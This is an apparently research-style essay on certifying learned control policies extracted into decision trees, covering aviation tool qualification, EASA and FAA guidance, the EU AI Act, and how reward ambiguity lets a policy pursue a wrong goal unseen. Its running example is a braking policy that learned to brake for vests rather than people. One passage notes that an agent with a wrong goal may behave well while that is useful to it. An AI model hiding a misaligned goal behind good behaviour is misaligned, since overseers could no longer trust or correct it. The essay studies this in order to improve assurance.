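The levels differ greatly in the work they require. A tool has to meet 76 objectives at TQL-1 and only 14 at TQL-5, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards. Most tools are at TQL-5, where the company needs no evidence of how the tool was developed.

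### What a qualified code generator has to show

In *DO-330/ED-215*, Pothon (2013) explains that the company using the tool writes the tool's operational requirements, which describe what it must do for that project and in what computing environment. The tool's developer expands these into detailed requirements, including every rule for translating input into source code and how the tool responds to bad input. For a decision tree, one rule might be that each question becomes an "if" statement with the same reading, the same comparison and the threshold at full precision. Reviewers check that the rules are right, and testers check that the tool follows them. The code generator that dropped decimals should fail at this stage.

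The user then tests the tool in the environment where it will run. Configuration control records which version the evidence applies to. If the tool changes, someone has to work out which tests to repeat, and even a new workstation requires some analysis. Qualification applies to only one project, although a company can reuse much of the evidence on the next one.

Pothon says that qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the aircraft software itself. Qualification gives engineers confidence that the code contains everything in the model and that the translation is correct. It provides no evidence about the model, and Pothon explicitly says that a code generator should not be used to verify one. A qualified generator will therefore translate a decision tree that brakes for vests into a program that does the same.

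### Checking the output instead

A tool may need no qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. EASA (2026) restated this rule in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and applied it to AI-based tools. If a company relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software notes that typical aerospace projects use an unqualified compiler, because tests of the finished software also check the compiler's work. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, found little incentive to qualify development tools under the previous version of DO-178, because checking their output achieved the same outcome with much less effort.

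Pothon points out that under DO-178C, a qualified code generator can let engineers skip some tests of the code against its detailed requirements. With an unqualified generator, they have to run those tests even after checking the code.

Many tool errors are harmless, such as a crash, code that the compiler rejects, or an incorrect comment. Pothon argues that a tool error affects safety only if the output fails to match the input and no later step detects the mismatch.

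One way to detect such errors is to generate the code twice. A second, independently developed generator produces code from the same tree, and a checker compares the two versions. Alternatively, a second tool works backwards from the code to a tree, which the checker compares with the original. By Pothon's analysis, this greatly reduces the qualification work. A single unchecked generator for level B software would need TQL-2. Here, the first generator needs no qualification, and the second generator and the checker need only TQL-5, provided that the company uses them only to verify the code. The two generators must not share parts such as code libraries, or they could make the same mistake. Regulators may not all accept this analysis, which Pothon published as a personal view after the Forum for Aeronautical Software failed to reach a consensus.

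### A braking function at level B

Suppose the warehouse company adapts its braking system for an aircraft that taxis without a pilot, and the safety assessment puts the system at level B. Airport ground staff also wear high-visibility vests, so the network again learns to brake for vests. The code comes from three tools: a trainer that produces the network, an extractor that produces the tree, and a code generator.

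If the company relied on all three without checking their output, each would presumably need TQL-2. This is clear for the code generator but less so for the trainer, because the criteria were not written with trainers in mind. In *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development*, Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues (2023) propose extending the criteria to tools that manage training data and train models.

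The company could instead check each tool's output, but the three tools differ in what there is to check it against.

| Tool | Output | What engineers can compare it with | Would the comparison reveal the vest fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator | Source code | The tree | No, because faithful code has the fault too |
| Extractor | Tree | The network | No, if the tree copies the fault |
| Trainer | Network | The requirements | Only if someone tests a person without a vest |

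The code generator is the easiest tool to check, because a tree has a simple structure. Engineers could store the tree as a table, with one row for each question, and have a short fixed program follow the rows. Pothon reports that checking the output of an unqualified generator has worked well for fixed data like this, whose content can be defined precisely. DO-178C requires engineers to verify all the behaviour that such data produces. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider this practical for small sets of parameters but impossible for large networks. A tree with a few hundred questions should be small enough to verify this way.

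### Checking the extractor

If the extractor converts the network exactly, it is a translator like the code generator, and the company can assess it in the same way. An extractor that works by imitation is harder to assess because its tree is meant to be simpler than the network. The company can't require the tree to match the network on every input, so the extractor's operational requirements would have to set a target, such as 99% agreement on a stated distribution of inputs. Both a tree that brakes for people and one that brakes for vests could meet that target.

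Random sampling is a smaller problem. Kornecki mentions the common view that only deterministic tools can be qualified, meaning tools that always give the same output for the same input in the same environment. An extractor that samples states at random could meet this requirement by using a fixed random seed.

Using two different tools might be more useful here than for code generation. Suppose the engineers extract ten trees from the same record, listing the readings in a different order each time so that ties between the vest and the outline can go either way. If each tree picked one of the two at random, all ten would make the same choice only once in 512 times. A solver can compare two trees by checking every pair of end points, one from each tree, for a state that reaches both but gets different actions. Two trees with 1,000 end points each give a million pairs, which a computer can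 check easily.

If one tree tests for vests and another for outlines, the solver will produce a state with an outline and no vest, even though the record contains no such state. The engineers could then run the network on that state and see that it doesn't brake. They would have to sort through many unimportant disagreements, such as slightly different steering, but could start with the states where one tree brakes and the other doesn't. This method could fail if the record contained even slight evidence that the network relies on vests, because all ten trees might then copy the fault.

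### What the trainer can be checked against

Kornecki describes development tools as translators that take one item as input and produce another. A trainer takes a reward and a simulator as input, and its operational requirements might include producing a policy with an average reward above some limit. The vest network meets that requirement easily. The trainer has made no error, so qualifying it, however thoroughly, would not have prevented the fault.

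The company can also check the network against requirements for the braking function. But it used learning to avoid specifying which combinations of readings should make the aircraft brake. It therefore has no detailed description to check the network against, whereas it can check the code against the tree.

When a network learns from labelled examples, the examples can partly fill this gap. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) treats its training images as software requirements, because each image comes with the correct answer. It also specifies what the images must cover, including three airports, four kinds of weather and distances from 10 to 16 metres. Reinforcement learning provides only a score for what the policy did, so there are no correct answers to use as requirements. Labelled images would also be just as ambiguous as the simulator if everyone in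 them wore a vest.

Still, some requirements are needed even when the policy is learned. The company can write "brake for every person in the aircraft's path" without knowing how to turn readings into braking decisions. It could then treat the tree as if a programmer had written it. Programmers make plenty of mistakes, and DO-178C requires checks on their work rather than qualifying them. If the engineers fully verified the tree against the requirements, they could argue that neither the trainer nor the extractor needed qualification.

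This is probably the best argument for turning a learned policy into rules before certification, but it is difficult to decide whether the verification is full.

### How a test plan can miss the visitor

DO-178C requires tests for every requirement, but the test for a requirement about people in general can involve only one kind of person. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev and colleagues ensured that each requirement had at least one real test image. By that standard, a single test image of a worker in a vest would cover the requirement "brake for every person".

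The standard also requires engineers to measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that no test runs may do something nobody intended. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same arithmetic. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case where testing a network on one randomly chosen input ran all of its code.

It works much better for a tree. Suppose the tree brakes for people except in dim light. That exception has its own branch, which daylight tests will never reach. An engineer who sees the untested branch will ask what it is for and find the fault.

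But if the tree brakes only for vests, a test with a worker in a vest runs the branch that brakes, and a test with an empty taxiway runs the branch that drives on. Together, the two tests run all the code and cover both outcomes of its only condition. The aircraft passes both, although neither test includes a person without a vest.

*Runway Sign Classifier* describes another kind of check, which works while the system is running. To reach level C, Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks with different designs, developed by different people using images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the networks' answers and blocks the output if they disagree about a sign's type or place it in clearly different positions. They set the limit for positions so that the system would stay available more than 95% of the time. They argue that each network then has to meet only level D.

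Two trainers could be used to check each other in the same way. If their networks had learned different cues, they would respond differently to a visitor in a dark jacket. But if both simulators put everyone in a vest, both networks could learn to brake for vests, and the monitor would detect no difference.

### Compilers and proof

Work on compilers shows how much assurance a translator can provide and gives good reason to check one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to generate random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, so nobody needed to know the correct output in advance.

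In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The random programs were much stranger than a list of "if" statements, so code from a decision tree would probably trigger few of these bugs. But a compiler's widespread use is not enough to show that it is correct.

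*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) describes CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, each with a precise definition of what its programs do. For each step, a computer-checked proof shows that the translated program behaves only in ways the previous version allows. Together, these proofs guarantee the same for the whole sequence, provided the C program has no undefined behavior.

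Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development. They had found errors in earlier versions, but in parts that the proof didn't cover. They also found that CompCert's description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Another program, the assembler, rejected the resulting code, so the mistake did no harm. But the proof couldn't have detected the mistake, because the proof relied on that description.

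In translation validation, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998, a checker tries to prove that each output of a translator matches its input, and engineers reject the output if the proof fails. This doesn't require a proof about the translator, which can be complicated, change often and even contain bugs, because only the checker has to be trusted. CompCert itself uses this approach for the step that assigns variables to the processor's registers.

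The same approach can make it easier to rely on a solver. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) studied having a verification tool write out its proof for a separate program to check. They investigated whether a company could qualify the checker instead of the much larger tool. For the braking system, such a checker could confirm a solver's proof about the tree, and a validator could confirm that the compiled program behaves like the tree.

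If both succeed, what the engineers proved about the tree also holds for the program, provided that the proof allowed for the program's rounding.

Ken Thompson argued in his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984) that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust the program, because the tools that build it have to be trustworthy too.

### Cars and railways

The 2018 edition of the automotive standard ISO 26262 assigns a tool confidence level (TCL) based on whether a tool's malfunction could insert an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how likely it is that someone would prevent or notice the malfunction. A tool is at TCL1, and needs no qualification, if it can do no such harm or if its errors would very probably be noticed. TCL2 and TCL3 are for tools whose errors are less likely to be noticed. The automotive standard thus considers later checks when classifying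 a tool, whereas aviation treats them as a reason not to qualify it.

The European rail standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, classifies tools by how they can affect the software. T1 tools, such as text editors used for documents, contribute nothing to the running program. T2 tools help with testing or verification and could miss a fault but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that directly or indirectly becomes part of the program. A company using a T3 tool needs evidence that the output matches its specification or that any failures in the output will be detected.

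Under the rail rules, the trainer, the extractor and the code generator would probably all be T3 tools, because each affects the program at least indirectly. A car maker could place the code generator at TCL1 if it compared all the code with the tree. TCL1 would be harder to justify for the trainer, because the car maker would have to show that somebody would notice if the network had learned to brake for vests.

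## Certifying the learning process or the finished product

A training tool can work as intended and still produce a network that brakes for vests, so regulators need more evidence than tests of the tool. The European regulator, EASA, wants to know how a company trained its policy as well as what the policy does. The US regulator, the FAA, reportedly wants more emphasis on the finished product. This disagreement matters to a company that has turned its network into rules, because rules are much easier to examine than a network but have no obvious place in guidance on machine learning.

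### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's approach is based on learning assurance, planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the objectives in EASA's concept papers, which set out the agency's expectations ahead of binding rules. Developers have to set requirements for data quality, including completeness and correct labels, and check that their data meets them. They also have to test the model on independent data and quantify how well it will generalise to new inputs.

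EASA's Objective LM-03 requires developers to identify the hardware and software of the training environment. If they want credit for the claim that training reliably produces a safe model, they must also qualify the environment as a tool. EASA prefers that they rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that will run on the aircraft.

Objective LM-06 requires developers to document every transformation between the trained model and the deployed one, and to show that none of them degrades the model's behaviour. Replacing a network with an extracted tree is arguably such a transformation, though a far bigger one than moving a model to different hardware. The natural evidence would be a fidelity test, which a tree that copied the vest rule perfectly would pass. LM-06 guards against the network's behaviour getting worse, so it wouldn't catch behaviour that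 was already wrong.

The data objectives are more likely to catch the vest fault. An auditor who asks whether the training covered everyone the vehicle will meet can discover that every simulated person wore a vest. This works even if the company extracted a tree that happens to brake for people, because the auditor examines the simulator, not the tree.

Certification depends heavily on the operational design domain, the developer's description of the conditions the system has to handle. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, reports that EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace a network's output to a written rule, so developers instead show that the output occurred under conditions they had declared. If the warehouse company declares that everyone on site wears a vest, its data count as complete and the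 auditor has no grounds to object.

In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA also says that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process", and that requirements may not be able to describe that behaviour fully. On that view, testing against requirements will always miss some behaviour, and evidence about training has to make up for it.

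### The FAA's objection

EASA and the FAA are both helping to develop a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. It adds a stage for data, training and model verification to the usual development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on this process and too little on evaluating the deployed product.

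This is an industry account of the FAA's position. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, and they cite the FAA's meetings with industry, not a published FAA text. They say that the FAA expects companies to set requirements for six characteristics of a trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain
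- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The vest network would do well on most of this list. If everyone in the test data wears a vest, its outputs match the expected ones, its error is low and small changes don't disturb it. Completeness testing would reveal a gap, but only if engineers test combinations of readings. The outline and vest readings each take both their values in training, so testing them separately reveals nothing missing, while testing them in pairs shows that "outline, no vest" never occurs.

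As Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, the second characteristic has an odd definition. Intended behaviour is whatever the model does inside its design domain, and unintended behaviour is whatever it does outside. Taken literally, if the domain includes visitors, driving past one would be intended behaviour. The FAA can hardly mean this, but a definition that sorts behaviour by where it happens has no category for competently pursuing the wrong goal.

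The two regulators' approaches are closer than the objection implies. The FAA's completeness requirement is about data, and EASA's objectives include many tests on the finished model. Both want the model to stay fixed in service. The FAA distinguishes "learned" from "learning" systems and will approve only learned ones at first, while EASA told Halldale for *Navigating the Runway* that its proposed rules don't permit learning during operations. A system that, like Lu and colleagues', kept refitting its rules to a network still in training would need a documented and controlled change for every update.

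The joint standard is also late. An August 2025 presentation of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to be addressed. By June 2026, ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, expected publication at the end of the year, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as still in development. EUROCAE's working group page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

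### A network that recommends altitudes

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one that went through. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial. It is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

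Collins first sent the FAA a three-part white paper covering the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, the document it usually uses for novel cases. The network had to meet the same standard as conventional software, with no allowance for being a small part of a larger program.

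Cofer works at Collins, and the account includes none of the test results, so it shows what kind of evidence the FAA accepted but not how good that evidence was. The evidence included the training procedure, which the FAA asked about even though it objects to too much emphasis on process and the function can do little harm.

The case was also easier than most reinforcement learning would be. The algorithm that the network replaced can presumably calculate the right altitude for any input, so engineers could measure the network's error on any input they chose. The warehouse company has no algorithm that gives the right answers to compare against.

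### Where extracted rules fall

The level B braking function in the previous section's aircraft, which taxis without a pilot, currently has no ordinary route to approval if it is a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if it comes from offline supervised learning. The first issue of the joint standard has nearly the same limits, stopping at level C and leaving reinforcement learning for a second issue.

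A decision tree might avoid both limits. DO-178C has an established route for level B, which applies whether a person or an algorithm devised the rules. So the company has a strong incentive to convert its network and present the tree as ordinary code. EASA's 2024 concept paper offers some evidence of this general pressure, remarking that high safety standards are pushing certain applicants towards knowledge-based AI, although most still propose systems that learn.

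EASA (2026) has proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The draft, Issue 3 of the concept paper, was open for comment from June to 12 August. It also covers "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent, as with the taxiing aircraft. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of such systems before 2035.

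The extracted tree could count as machine learning, symbolic AI or a traditional program. In the EASA slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. Symbolic AI, also called logic- and knowledge-based AI, solves problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, as expert systems do. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* adds that Proposed Issue 3 separates symbolic AI from traditional programs, in which people wrote every rule by hand and can trace it.

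While it runs, an extracted tree looks like a traditional program. It works through a fixed list of comparisons and has no engine that draws conclusions from a store of knowledge. But no person wrote its rules. One learning algorithm trained the network, and another, such as CART, fitted the tree to data from the network. Under Waller's definitions, the tree therefore seems best classed as a product of machine learning. This is even clearer for a tree that engineers get by exact conversion, since it is the same learned function in another notation. The logic programs that Baugh and colleagues extract are harder to place, because Waller lists inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, under symbolic AI.

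According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance includes rule extraction, along with heat maps, among the techniques for explaining a neural network. The extracted rules go into the certification file while the network continues to run. A clean tree can then hide a wrong goal in the network, so a regulator who accepts an extracted tree as an explanation should ask how the tree behaves on inputs that the record didn't contain.

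Whether conversion leads to a lighter regime in aviation may then depend on the regulator. The FAA's principles favour existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and a company could reasonably argue that DO-178C is adequate for a few hundred readable rules. EASA may be less receptive, since it has stated that behaviour can't be separated from the learning process. According to the blog post, Proposed Issue 3 could also allow a reduction of one assurance level for a system that makes operations demonstrably safer overall. Converting a system into rules wouldn't qualify it for this reduction, which depends on the system's effect on safety.

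### The EU AI Act

The same question arises more broadly in European law. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Under Recital 12, the definition shouldn't cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically. If an extracted tree fell under that exclusion, the Act wouldn't apply to it.

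A decision tree extracted from a trained network probably still counts as an AI system under the EU AI Act. The exclusion for rules defined solely by natural persons doesn't apply, because an algorithm chose the tree's questions and thresholds. The tree can also meet the requirement that a system "infers how to generate outputs", even though it is now fixed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition apply that phrase to the phase in which a system is built, and they allow a feature in the definition to be absent when the system is used. The tree's inference took place when the network trained and when CART fitted the tree. The guidelines aren't binding and they exempt some very simple systems, so a company with a three-line rule might have an argument for exemption, but the argument is poor for a tree of several hundred questions.

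If an engineer typed the tree's rules into a program by hand, the program would look exactly like one a person had designed. Legally this should change nothing, because the thresholds still came from training, but an inspector could discover their origin only from the company's records.

Developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must keep technical documentation covering the design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and, where relevant, the training methods and the origin and selection of the training data. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data, but only the criteria for test data apply if development involved no model training. A company that could present its tree as untrained would avoid substantial compliance work, which is another reason the building phase matters.

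The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. As adopted, it applied the high-risk duties to stand-alone uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

These duties reach aircraft only through aviation law, so aircraft are on a separate timetable. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA responded in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA told Halldale that companies will need traceable data that accurately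 represent the conditions of use. Of the requirements, this is the most likely to reveal a simulator that doesn't match those conditions.

### A test for every branch

If a regulator accepts the tree as conventional software, the company gains two checks that are of little use on a network. The simpler one is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests run. DO-178C requires more of it at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

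One test can cover a whole neural network, but the number of tests for a tree depends on its size. A tree with q yes-or-no questions has q + 1 end points, and each test reaches only one of them, so taking every decision both ways requires at least q + 1 tests. The smaller drone trees would each need about 1,800. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree would need at least 385, about a tenth of the 3,984 needed for DAgger's 7,967-node tree. Since each question in these trees has a single condition, the extra requirement at level A adds no tests.

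This advantage disappears if the company stores the tree as a table that a short fixed program reads. A few tests will then run every line of the program, whatever the table contains, so the engineers will have to count table rows instead of lines of code.

The tests also have to come from the requirements, not the code. When a branch remains untested, the engineers must find out why. They may have forgotten a test, the requirements may be incomplete, or the branch may be there for another configuration of the product. Otherwise, the branch has no purpose and the engineers must remove it. A learned tree can easily contain branches that have no purpose.

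### Tracing each branch to a requirement

The other check is traceability, the documented links from each requirement to the code that implements it, and back. SAE International and EUROCAE say machine learning breaks with conventional practice in two ways. People can't directly understand a model's design, and the detailed design, which a machine developed, doesn't trace directly to the system's purpose. Converting a network into a tree solves the first problem but not the second. An engineer can read the question "is the distance to the nearest shelf below 2.7 metres?" without knowing why it is there.

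Suppose the warehouse company has three requirements: brake for every person ahead, don't hit the shelving, and deliver the pallet. The engineers go through a small extracted tree and look for the requirement behind each branch.

| Branch | Requirement it seems to serve |
|---|---|
| Vest ahead: brake | Brake for every person |
| No vest, shelf within 1 metre: brake | Don't hit the shelving |
| No vest, no shelf near, in aisle 7: slow down | None |
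| Anything else: drive on | Deliver the pallet |

No requirement refers to aisle 7, so somebody has to explain that branch. The engineers check the simulator and find that workers on foot always stepped out of aisle 7. The network had learned to be careful in that aisle rather than around people. No test had failed, and nobody needed to suspect the problem beforehand, because the rule stood out for having no requirement behind it. This makes traceability one of the few checks that can expose a wrong goal nobody has thought of.

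However, the vest branch passes review, because an engineer used to seeing people in vests will link it to the requirement about people and move on. The link records only that the branch helps meet the requirement, not that it fully meets it.

Tracing in the other direction, from requirements to code, is stricter if the requirements are detailed enough. Under DO-178C, developers refine general requirements into low-level ones from which a programmer could write the code directly. For braking, such a requirement would have to name a reading, such as "brake when the outline reading exceeds 0.5 within 3 metres". The engineers would then search the tree for a question about outlines and find none, which is as clear a warning as a branch without a requirement.

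The company can probably write such requirements for braking, where it knows what it wants. Writing them for steering through a busy warehouse will be much harder, and most branches of a large tree are likely to concern decisions like these. At ten minutes a branch, tracing 1,800 branches to their requirements would take 300 hours, and many would trace to nothing more specific than "deliver the pallet".

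### Requirements written from the tree

DO-178C allows "derived requirements", which don't come from a higher-level requirement. Developers have to justify each one and report it to the people who assess the system's safety. This is sensible for details such as how often a program reads a sensor. But with an extracted tree, developers could easily label every unexplained branch a derived requirement, and those branches would no longer stand out as unexplained.

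Suppose the engineers extract the tree first and then base the low-level requirements on it. They write "the vehicle shall brake when the vest reading exceeds 0.6" and justify it by noting that site rules require vests. For the third branch they write "the vehicle shall slow down in aisle 7", because workers are common there. Both reasons sound plausible, and every branch now traces to a requirement and vice versa. The vehicle still drives past the visitor, even though the tree passes every test written from these requirements, coverage is complete, and the safety file is in order.

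Engineers can make the same mistake faster with software that generates a test for each path through the tree and uses the tree's own output as the expected answer. These tests can find compiler errors, but they can't find errors in the tree because they count whatever it outputs as correct.

An existing product can sometimes properly serve as the specification. Christensen and colleagues describe a certification argument for the networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables. In this argument, the tables count as the formal specification, so complete agreement with them counts as exhaustive verification against the requirements. This is reasonable because the tables existed before the networks and people had examined them separately against equations of flight and many simulated encounters. A tree used as the source of its own requirements has not been examined in this way.

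The order of work is therefore part of the evidence. A company could place its safety requirements under configuration control before it extracts the tree, or have somebody who has never seen the tree write them. Dated records would let an auditor check this. Safety assessors could also count the derived requirements and look first at those that affect braking. In the example there are only two, and an assessor who asks what happens to a person without a vest, or in aisle 6, will find both faults. If the assessor receives 1,700 derived requirements at once, each with a one-sentence justification, those two will be hard to notice.

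## Whether traceable rules can replace scrutiny of training

A company with a small, fully checked tree could object that a regulator who asks for training records is asking about something that is no longer in the product. The objection has four premises:

1. Only the rule set chooses the vehicle's actions.
2. The rule set never changes.
3. The specification captures everything that matters about those actions.
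4. The checks cover every permitted input.

If all four are true, how the company trained the network does not affect what the vehicle does, so nobody needs to examine the training.

### The argument for ignoring training

The engineers have proved that the tree chooses an acceptable action for every permitted input. That result does not refer to the network, the reward or the simulator. If two companies ended up with the same tree, one through careful training and the other because a saboteur wrote it, their vehicles would always brake at the same moments given the same readings. It would be odd to approve one and reject the other.

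A fixed function such as the saboteur's tree has no goal, bad or otherwise, beyond what it does. It can wait for a better opportunity only if one of its inputs is something like the date, and then anyone can read the tree's test on that input. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively even in much richer systems. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to decide. People could argue in the same way about whether a tree "wants" to protect people, workers or vests, but engineers who have the whole tree can predict what it will do without settling that question.

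Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue the opposite, that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent's goal. They point out that an agent may fail because it lacks ability, and that an agent with a wrong goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. They studied a language model that moves through a grid to a goal square, and recovered from its internal activity a rough map of where it and the goal were. Their argument is a good reason to look inside a network, but it doesn't apply once a tree is in control, because a tree has nothing inside it beyond its rules.

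### Testing the premises

A technician can confirm the first premise by checking which program the vehicle runs. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into the hardware, which would run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. They would also use secure hardware to enforce rules about who may change the requirements, which would help with the second premise.

But the readings a tree uses often come from a trained detector, which can have faults that the tree doesn't show. The company still has to examine how the detector learned, though it may be able to stop doing so for the braking policy.

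A stored tree can fail when its surroundings change. Suppose the tree brakes when the vest reading exceeds 0.6, and the company buys new vests that reflect less light and read 0.5. The vehicle no longer brakes for workers who wear them, although nobody has altered the program. A person or a monitor therefore has to detect when real inputs leave the range that the engineers checked.

The third premise is the weakest, because the finished file doesn't show what the specification omits. An engineer can read the specification, the proof and the tree and find no mention of people without vests.

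Rules do best on the fourth premise, since a solver can check a decision tree on every permitted input. But the company decides which inputs are permitted, and it may follow the site rules and leave out inputs with people not wearing vests.

The argument is valid, and its premises are true for some products. Its weakness is that it treats training only as a cause of behaviour. Training can't affect the vehicle any further once the tree is fixed, but training records can still be the best evidence of what the specification and the list of permitted inputs left out.

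### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The engineers might hope to do without those records by using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a network's goal from its behaviour by looking for the reward its policy maximises. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identify the main difficulty: many rewards make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. In a simulator where everyone wears a vest, a penalty for hitting people and a penalty for hitting vest-wearers also lead to the same optimal policy.

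Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This criterion excludes the zero reward, but it can't distinguish a penalty based on people from one based on vests, because both give the same score to everything that happens in the simulator.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem gets worse if the agent might be bad at pursuing its goal. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Any reward fits any policy if the planner can be anything. For a given tree, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

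- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the tree does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the tree does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this tree, with a reward of zero

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these odd pairs are among the simplest that fit, so preferring the simplest explanation would not rule them out. They also show that if a sensible pair fits, the pair with both the planner and the reward reversed fits too and is about equally simple. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a vehicle that is good at protecting people from one that tries to hit them but is bad at it.

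Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but they assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. Engineers with an extracted tree and a good simulator are in much the same position. Even complete knowledge of behaviour isn't enough to identify the goal without further assumptions.

A training log can support such assumptions because it records the reward and the algorithm that maximised it, but it doesn't prove them either. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents had a correct reward and still learned to run to the right.

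### When the ambiguity matters

Often nobody needs to know the goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise condition. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result that somebody wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if, for all rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

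The company can see what its fixed tree will do by reading the tree, so it doesn't need to know which of the rewards that fit the tree is the right one. The ambiguity matters when the company wants to predict what more training will produce, or what a network will do in untested conditions.

Suppose that, in training, a turn is equally likely to lead to a full shelf or an empty one. A reward of 10 for a full shelf and 0 for an empty one averages 5, and so does the reverse. Both rewards make the turn equally attractive, so the policy's behaviour can't show which one produced it. At a new site where every shelf is full, the turn is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, and an action's outcome probabilities are different at the new site, then for any average value you choose,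 some reward fits the old behaviour and gives the action that value at the new site.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent that acts on an internal model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two internal models fit everything the AI has done so far. If patients started taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would choose one treatment under the first model and the other under the second.

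Past behaviour can sometimes rule out an action under a new condition. Bellot and colleagues show how to compute a number from past behaviour that must be above zero for this to happen. The number tends to be higher when the new condition was common in training, and it approaches −1, its lowest possible value, as the condition's share of the training data approaches zero. For a person without a vest, past behaviour would therefore rule out neither braking nor driving on. The result assumes that an agent chooses the best action according to its model, and this assumption may describe a small braking network poorly.

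### What the training records add

The tree shows whether it tests for vests or for outlines. It doesn't show that the two tests always gave the same result in training. That information is in the data log, and it would lead an engineer to test the tree on a person without a vest.

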